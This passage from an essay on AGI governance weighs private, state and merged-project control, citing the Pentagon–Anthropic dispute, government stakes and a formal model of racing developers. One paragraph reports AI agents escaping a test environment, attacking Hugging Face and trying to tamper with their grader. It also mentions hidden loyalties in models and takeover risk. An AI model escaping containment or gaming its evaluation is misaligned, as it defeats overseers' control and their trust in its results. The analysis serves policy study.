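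The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their stake. According to figures in Financial Express, each owns about 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock after the listing, worth close to $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Those personal shares give each founder another 1.6 per cent of the votes. If all seven voted together, they would cast about 61 per cent of the votes.

However, the trust controls the majority of the board, not the founders, and it is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust has no claim on the company's profits. It cannot dismiss Amodei or halt a training run itself, but it can replace directors until the board does so. This is a check on managers who want to put profit ahead of safety, provided the trustees learn of the problem in time and are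 willing to act against people who know far more about the technology. But replacing directors is slow, and a company improving its AI at ten times the old pace could get far ahead while the trustees looked for new ones.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason. The legal form lets directors put safety first but does much less to compel them, since directors who put profit first could usually say they had weighed the other interests and found them less pressing.

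OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, where Anthropic has a trust. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the operating company, which, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. The foundation then owned about 26 per cent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 per cent, though later investment will have changed these figures. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

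OpenAI's history also shows that formal control can give a board little real power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees have clearer powers than that board had, but they would face the same difficulty if employees and major suppliers sided with the managers. A company whose AI did most of the work would depend less on its employees, which would weaken their informal power to support or oppose a chief executive.

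Both structures protect a company's mission from investors who want faster profits. Anthropic's also makes a hostile takeover harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes. But they only determine who directs the company and don't limit how powerful it can become. If Anthropic came to dominate the market, seven founders and five trustees would hold most of the votes that mattered, and none of them would answer to the public.

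### Whether a responsible company can restrain the others

Even if these safeguards worked perfectly and one company put safety before profit, it would still have competitors. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the economist Joshua Gans models whether such a company could limit the harm from AGI that profit-seeking firms sell. He concludes that it could not, even under assumptions that favour it: the dangers are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will pay for them at the expense of profit.

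The company can try to prevent harm by deterring profit-seeking firms from developing unrestricted AGI, or by winning their customers once the product exists. Gans finds that winning enough customers would be prohibitively expensive. The company therefore also fails to deter anyone, since its rivals can still expect to sell their product.

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost arises. Suppose a customer values an unrestricted AGI service at $100 a month and a safe one at $80, because the safe one refuses some requests. Each costs $30 a month to run. The profit-seeking firm that sells the unrestricted service will cut its price to $30 rather than lose the customer, which leaves the customer $70 better off. The safe service can match that only by charging $10, so it loses $20 a month on each customer. With 100 million customers, the loss is $24 billion a year, and it continues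 for as long as the rival is willing to sell at $30.

Gans's earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, claimed that the responsible company would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted products. The published version makes the weaker claim that the company could do so, but at a prohibitive cost. This matters because a cost that is prohibitive for a group of philanthropists may be affordable for a government.

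Several of the model's assumptions are open to challenge. Banks and hospitals might prefer the safe product, which would then need no subsidy. An intelligence explosion might put the responsible company so far ahead that it never had to compete for customers, but it would then hold the unchecked power its governance was supposed to prevent. The easiest assumption to drop is that firms can sell unrestricted AGI without paying for the harm it does. In the example, if the law made the seller pay $20 a month per customer for that harm, its lowest price would rise to $50. The safe service could then match that offer by charging $30, which would cover its running cost. The model is therefore strongest as an argument against relying on responsible companies instead of regulation. It gives little reason to think that private control would fail where the law made dangerous products expensive to sell.

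### The case for private control

Defenders of private control can fairly reply that these criticisms compare real companies with an ideal alternative. Property and company law already settle who may sell an asset, who pays when it causes damage and what directors owe shareholders, and courts have centuries of experience applying these laws. A new public body in charge of AGI would have to make up many of its rules as it went along, possibly during a crisis.

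The law also protects companies from governments. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let its models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A government department running its own AGI project could not have gone to court to defend a similar refusal. The same legal protection would also help a company with worse motives.

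Much of this experience comes from companies far weaker than the states that regulated them, and from disputes where there was time to go to court. The court took six months to rule in Anthropic's case, and competition cases often take years. In the earlier example, the company with a three-month lead had about six months to make its advantage permanent.

Customers and rivals act faster, as OpenAI's price cuts suggest. They are the main reason to expect wide access under private control, because a company in a competitive market earns more by selling a good model cheaply to many people than by reserving it for a few. Competition does less to spread income. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees may each hold vested shares worth at least $1 million, according to Dagens PS. People who lose work to the company's models gain nothing from its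 success unless they own shares or receive public support. Customers also have little say beyond switching to another developer.

As a last resort, a government can overrule a company. The US government threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, and later designated the company a supply chain risk. It could order federal agencies to stop using Claude without losing much, because other companies sold models of similar quality. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, the same order would deprive the government of the best AI available.

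## State control: from equity stakes to a single national project

A government does not have to seize an AI company to gain control over it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, public contracts and control over chips, and that in this sense it has already begun. That definition is very broad, since a government that buys software from a company does not run the company. It is more useful to ask what officials can make a company do, and who can stop them:

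| Form of control | What it lets a government do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set the terms of its own purchases and shut out suppliers that refuse them | The company can give up the business |
| Compulsory orders | Make a company accept work for national defence | The wording of the law, and the courts |
| Equity stakes | Collect part of the profits and, with voting or veto rights, block some decisions | The terms of the stake, and the other shareholders |
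| Direction | Tell companies what to train, whom to serve and what to withhold | The companies keep their own owners, staff and lawyers |
| Nationalisation | Appoint the managers and decide everything an owner can decide | Legislators, judges and voters |
| Secret project | Do all of this without public knowledge | The few outsiders who know about it |

The order is approximate. A small non-voting stake gives a government less power than a compulsory order does, but it lasts longer. Officials may also get their way without using any formal power. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes how two officials might visit each leading developer, ask to follow its progress and mention the laws against exporting military technology. The essay is by a non-lawyer and takes its list of laws from AI chatbots, so the threat might fail in court, but many companies would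 probably cooperate without testing it.

### Procurement and compulsion: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can put on a company as its customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

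In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

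Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

The law before the California court covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company cannot reach or alter Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government no longer claimed otherwise. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment,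 and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority read the act as requiring no malicious intent. The judges wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and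 upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings conflict only in part. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, which concerned a different law, but it rejected free speech and due process claims of the kind Lin had accepted. Lin also described the two forbidden uses as contractual limits that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, whereas the appeals court majority relied on restrictions built into the model.

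Anthropic has therefore won against one designation and lost against the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the latter as still in force. It applies only to Pentagon work, so other agencies can still buy Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

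This weakens one argument for private control, that courts protect companies which refuse a government's demands. Here the protection was partial. A preliminary order from Lin suspended most of the measures for more than five months before her final ruling, but judges tend to defer to the executive in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

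The appeals court's reading of the law could also affect companies other than Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned that this reading would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, but National Law Review's analysis for contractors also says the government could use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

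Although the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, it had still not obtained Claude for the two forbidden uses, which was what it originally wanted. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newer models, and in April the National Security Agency began using Mythos, according to press reports that Lin cites. As a customer, a government has much less control over what a company builds than over its own purchases. A compulsory order would have given the government more control, because Anthropic could not have escaped it by giving up the contract. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to impose one, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a model without its maker's restrictions.

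### Shares as a means of control

The federal government has committed only about $10 billion to its 41 shareholdings, and up to $8.9 billion of that is for Intel, according to figures from two think tanks reported by CBS News. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced the deal for the government's stake, saying he had suggested 10 per cent and the chief executive had agreed.

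The rights attached to a stake can matter more than its size. The U.S. government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some company decisions. A large non-voting stake would bring in more money but would not let officials block those decisions.

The White House can also influence a company without owning any of it. CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after a series of scandals. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" the government to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that there is no conflict of interest.

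Officials have also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or a portion of their profits, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Buying 10 per cent of Anthropic at its value when it listed would cost about $150 billion, 15 times as much as the government has committed to its whole portfolio. So a developer is more likely to hand over shares in return for something other than money, such as contracts, chips or lenient treatment.

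Kalash warns that under this kind of bargain, a government that owns part of a developer may hesitate to investigate it, break it up or make it pay for the harm its products cause. He would separate the body that holds the shares from those that regulate and buy AI, and would cap or suspend its voting rights. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the existing stakes, comparing the government to a referee who owns part of the teams. He adds that Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues but did not approve these stakes.

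The lack of approval matters for the concentration of power because the shares give influence to the president and not to the legislature. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the stakes when they take control of Congress in 2027. So far, the stakes are evidence that a president can acquire influence over companies quickly and without legislation. None of the holdings that CBS News lists is in a frontier developer, and nothing in its account suggests that the government has used its shares to direct AI research.

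### Taking ownership

Outright nationalisation has supporters on the left. At the end of October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the United States to take over its AI companies. When he reprinted the column in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he explained that their owners should receive nothing. His main argument is about sovereignty. He argues that a few executives control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone and that may eliminate office jobs on a huge scale, while the public cannot see what happens inside the companies. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to take control.

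The law makes nationalisation difficult. Ordering a company to supply the government is different from taking ownership of it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Compensation for Anthropic alone could be around $1.5 trillion, or less if its shares had already fallen.

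Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would make them part of the state. Had it happened in 2026, the officials in charge would have been the same ones who threatened Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance. Someone who distrusts both the executives and the administration therefore needs a further argument for preferring the administration. Ackerman argues that the people ought to be sovereign, but public ownership achieves this only if the people can control the officials.

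Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and the "soft" version, in which it takes shares or a portion of the profits. He argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. Once the government owns AI systems, he says, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they will miss things that competitors would have tried. He would deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

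This is a good argument against giving one agency all AI research, where a single mistaken decision could close off a promising approach. It is less convincing against a small non-voting stake, which would leave technical decisions to the company's managers. It also depends on continued competition. If one company had already pulled far ahead by using AI to do its research, keeping the state out would not restore the market's ability to discover which approaches work.

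### The Manhattan Project as a test

A secret government project would be the most concentrated form of state control, and the United States has run one before. The Army hid the Manhattan Project's cost, about $2 billion, in its budgets from all but a few leaders of Congress. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into war spending, asked about one of the project's sites. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did.

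The secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and Stalin knew of the project before Truman, by then president, received a full briefing in April 1945. Putting all the work in one guarded programme therefore kept out most of the people who might have questioned how the government would use the bomb, but not the most important rival.

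Congress recovered its authority quickly. In 1946 it gave control of nuclear technology to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to supervise it. This is the best evidence for the view that democratic institutions can cope with a secret project once they learn of it.

An AGI project would be harder to hide completely than the Manhattan Project, because companies already employ thousands of people and run large data centres to develop AI. But officials would only need to hide what the newest models could do. Congress could also lose its power over the budget, since a project that sold AI services might pay for itself, whereas the bomb brought in no income. And AGI could help officials outmanoeuvre their own legislature through strategy, surveillance and, in the worst case, a coup, while an atomic bomb is of little use for this. The Manhattan Project shows that Congress can fund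 an enormous project for years without knowing what it is, but it gives much less assurance that Congress could regain control of an AGI project.

### One Western project or several

In a Forethought paper, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how replacing the West's competing AGI developers with a single project would affect racing within the West, racing with China, the security of the models, and the concentration of power.

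Racing within the West would probably decrease, because no Western rival would be left. The reduction might be modest, since teams inside the project could still compete with one another. Regulation could also slow down several companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers want and can recognise them. A merger would remove these benefits along with the pressure to cut corners.

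The effect on the race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. A country with a long lead can stop to test a dangerous system before its rival catches up. Combining all of the West's chips in one project might lengthen the lead, and so, oddly, faster American progress could reduce the pressure to race. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Invented numbers show how much this matters:

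| Scenario | Months until US reaches AGI | Months until China reaches AGI | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several US developers | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| US merges its developers, China does not react | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Both countries merge their developers | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Both merge, and bureaucracy delays the US project by 4 months | 22 | 24 | 2 |

If the United States and China both merge their developers, the United States keeps the same lead as before, but AGI arrives six months earlier, so everyone has less time to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson list other ways in which a merger could backfire. A single project might be slow and less inventive. China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which the West depends on for chips. And if politicians justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a long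 lead. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net effect is unclear.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them and access to the government's best defences. But it would also be a much more valuable target, so attackers might strike earlier and try harder. Some weaknesses grow with the total number of employees and buildings, so a very large project might even be easier to penetrate than several small ones. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

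### How a merger concentrates power

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, though they do not know by how much. They identify three ways it would do so.

With no Western rivals, a single national project would hold all the resources now divided among several companies. It would also escape the scrutiny of competitors, who have the technical skill to recognise wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. Competing developers have an incentive to show customers that their AI does not secretly favour its maker, but a monopoly could refuse to do so without losing customers. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty in its models.

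People outside the project would also have less access to advanced AI. Unlike a company with competitors, a government project could keep its best systems for itself without losing business. The gap between insiders and the public would then grow even if the technology advanced no faster than before.

Finally, the project would be more closely tied to the executive. A president has limited time, so can supervise one developer more closely than five. The project would gain access to the government's money, intelligence and armed forces, and the government would no longer have an independent source of advice about AI.

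The dispute with Anthropic illustrates a benefit of keeping companies independent. The public learned about the Pentagon's demand because a separate company with its own reputation refused it and said so. In a merged project, the same objection would have been an internal memo, and officials could have dismissed the person who wrote it. But having several companies did not prevent the uses that Anthropic objected to, and it gave the Pentagon alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

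A well-designed project could imitate some of the benefits of competition. It could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians, buy media companies or earn money beyond a set limit, and require it to publish what its systems can do. But Hadshar and Davidson consider these policies weaker than competition because officials could reverse all of them. They have also seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring the rules.

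The comparison somewhat overstates the protection competition offers, because competition is a reliable check only while the competitors are closely matched. Both kinds of safeguard are therefore weakest when progress is fastest. But rivals already exist and will resist being shut down, whereas officials would have to write the rules for a single project while gaining power from it.

### How sure Hadshar and Davidson are

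Their best guess is that a merger would do net harm, mainly because it would concentrate power. This view is tentative, but they think no one should be very confident that a merger would be good. Their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that the risk of misaligned AI taking over is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent would care more about racing and less about who holds power, and might accept a merger even if it slowed AI development only slightly.

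In reaching their conclusion, Hadshar and Davidson also assume that, without a merger, the government could regulate competing developers well enough to limit the harm from racing, and could make them protect their models. The White House has since ruled out mandatory licensing and relied on a voluntary accord, which casts doubt on this assumption. But the government's treatment of Anthropic strengthens their concern about bringing AI development under the executive. They partly anticipate the common cause of both developments. A government that regulates several companies badly is also likely to run a single project badly, so they think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

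They also reject the claim that a merger is bound to happen. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. And a government that wants AGI for national security can hire contractors without owning or merging them, as it does for aircraft and missiles.

### The case for the state

The best argument for state control is William MacAskill's point, in a Forethought note, that corporate boards were not designed to hold political power and have not been tested in that role. Even if the chief executive of a company with AGI obeyed the board, the largest shareholders would be in charge, and they probably represent a small fraction of society. Democracy is the best way of controlling political power that anyone has tried, and it has a much stronger claim to people's acceptance.

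The Anthropic dispute also gives this argument some force. Hegseth said that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. Many people who dislike his policies would accept the principle, since a less scrupulous company could also use control over an army's AI to get its way. Anthropic replied that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a use could be legal without voters having approved it. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but until it does, the company's refusal gives people protection that the law does not provide.

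MacAskill's point about testing also applies, in part, to the state. Elections, courts and a free press have restrained governments that needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, but no democracy has had to restrain a government that could replace most of these people with AI. Public support for democracy is not entirely secure either, as MacAskill cites a survey in which 31 per cent of people in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project approved of government by a strongman or by the armed forces. If several democracies shared control, as he prefers, the others could resist one that became authoritarian. His argument therefore favours governments over companies but counts against a single national project, and he does not claim that it settles the question overall.

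State control could also improve security and make it easier to slow down. A state can use counter-intelligence against spies in ways that a company cannot. A single project with a comfortable lead could stop for six months to study a dangerous system, whereas a company in a competitive market might lose its customers if it did so. The essay on whether governments will control AGI adds that governments are usually more patient than companies, and that fewer independent projects mean fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous system or misuse it. But it also warns that a race between governments with a history of war and distrust could be worse than one between companies. The extra patience helps most if rival states agree to slow down together, and a national project built to win a race makes that agreement harder to reach.

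State ownership could also spread the income from AGI more widely than private ownership would. The profits would go to the treasury, and a legislature could distribute them to everyone, including people who own no shares. Public access to the best systems is less certain, because a government does not depend on customers and could decide that the systems are too dangerous to share. Citizens would have a say through elections, but only over decisions they knew about. People in other countries would have no vote, and their governments would have a strong reason to build their own AGI.

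## Uncoordinated racing: why competing developers cut safety

Several independent developers can limit one another's power, but they may also race. A company that spends three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour loses three months to a rival that skips the tests, so each company has a reason to test less than it would without rivals.

### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple model to calculate how much safety teams would give up in such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

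A team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff from doing so is almost *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

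*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the runner-up, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and *e* = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.35. The runner-up would prefer a 35 per cent chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.25, where the runner-up could win only by abandoning all precautions, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 the runner-up minds losing less, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent.

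To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and *e* = 1, the average risk with *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The formula doesn't apply to a lone team, which has no competitors and can take full precautions.

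These percentages depend on how much a team can gain by cutting corners, which nobody has measured for AGI, so they are not forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, skill would matter more than corner-cutting, and the average risk for two teams at *e* = 1 would fall from 67 to 23 per cent. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. In this version of the model, risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as the leader gets further ahead.

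Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. If the losers received part of the winner's income, they would have less reason to take risks to win. Spreading the benefits of AGI could therefore make the race to build it safer, provided the developers believed the promise.

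### Why knowing more can make the race worse

The paper's most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these average risks when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
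|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to allow for what that rival could do, whereas a team that knows nothing can only respond to the average rival. Letting teams know one another's capabilities, rather than only their own, reduces the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, as on the right of the table. It is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities when skill matters much more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win.

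In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that teams know nothing even about themselves, on the grounds that researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption is less realistic for companies that publish their scores on the same benchmarks every few weeks. These companies know a lot about one another's released models but much less about those in development, so they are somewhere between the last two rows.

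Secrecy also has drawbacks that the model omits. Armstrong and colleagues accept that it can make agreements harder to reach, because teams that hide their work trust one another less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a secretive race makes public debate about the dangers harder. People outside the developers would then have even less say.

### What the model leaves out

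There is no government in the model. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested to Armstrong that he add a regulator. The same reasoning that produced *D*/*e* shows how much difference one could make. Take the earlier race, with a lead of 0.25 and *e* = 1, and suppose the law sets a minimum safety level of 0.6:

| Whom the rule binds | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
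|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.85 | 15% |
| Only the leader | Runner-up | Just under 0.35 | About 65% |

If the rule binds both teams, the runner-up can't drop below 0.6, so the leader can choose 0.85, well above the minimum, and still finish first. If the rule binds only the leader, the less capable team wins and the risk is still high. A developer that wanted to be careful would therefore have good reason to ask for regulation, as long as it covered everyone.

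Another simplification is that the teams choose their safety levels once. Real developers choose again with every model and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead has teams go through many rounds of development, and in each round precautions cost money and slow a team down. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar model in which two teams divide the income from each round according to their speed. If skipping precautions makes one team three times as fast as the other, that team takes three quarters of the income and also gets closer to the final prize.

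Repeated interaction can discourage developers from cutting corners on safety, because a team that does so today may provoke its rival into doing the same tomorrow. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the textbook conditions under which this threat sustains cooperation: the players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can see what everyone else does. An AGI race fits these conditions poorly, because its developers may expect one winner soon and much of their work is invisible to outsiders. But cooperation can also survive when players see one another's actions imperfectly or don't know when the game will end.

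*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that closeness and rivalry matter. Participants chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. Repeated unsafe choices increased their personal risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. The data did not support the planned comparison of these risk levels or show that participants' attitudes to risk mattered. Participants seemed to play less safely when they fell behind or when their opponent had just made an unsafe choice, and more safely when they were ahead. These patterns come only from exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Participants also risked only their own payoffs, while an AGI disaster would harm people who had no part in the race.

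Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer can cause serious trouble while still testing its models. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment during an ordinary test of their hacking skills, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. If unfinished models can do this, each additional developer adds to the risk of accidents, even if it has no chance of winning.

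The model leaves out what the winner does next, which is its most important omission for comparing the four arrangements. Enmity covers only how the teams view one another's victories, and the rest of the world has no payoff. A single team is therefore ideal in the model, even though its owner might go on to dominate everyone else. This means the model cannot be used to judge whether merging developers is worth the concentration of power.

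### How competition can raise safety

Competition can make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who won't fly with a company whose planes crash, and buyers of AI may also prefer a system that does what they ask and doesn't delete their files. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. When developers try to outdo one another on safety, people call it a race to the top.

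Suppose, as a small change to the model, that customers' demand for safety gives a team back half the speed it loses to precautions, for instance through extra income that pays for chips. The runner-up then has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.25 and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the risk falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If demand gave back all the lost speed, teams would have no reason to cut safety.

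Customer demand for safety works best against dangers that customers face themselves. A bank will pay for a model that keeps the bank's records secret, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus. The worst dangers of AGI, such as losing control of it, would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, and customers could not easily check for them beforehand.

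Developers sometimes copy one another's safety measures. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with badges, desks and laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls Anthropic's promise credible because it costs money, puts confidential information at risk and limits what managers can do. The speed of OpenAI's response suggests that neither company wanted to look less careful than the other. But hosting evaluators does not slow a company down much, so the promise was easy to match.

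### How developers behaved in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy fits the model closely. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its restraint therefore depends on the size of its lead, as restraint does in the model through *D*/*e*.

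In the model, a leader still takes some precautions. At *e* = 1, it gives up exactly as much speed as it has to spare. Anthropic's handling of Mythos looks like an example. The company held Mythos back from February to June out of caution, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

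OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the race model. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training for two weeks. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI had at most a slight lead over Anthropic at the time, so the race model predicts that it would take almost no precautions unless enmity was very low.

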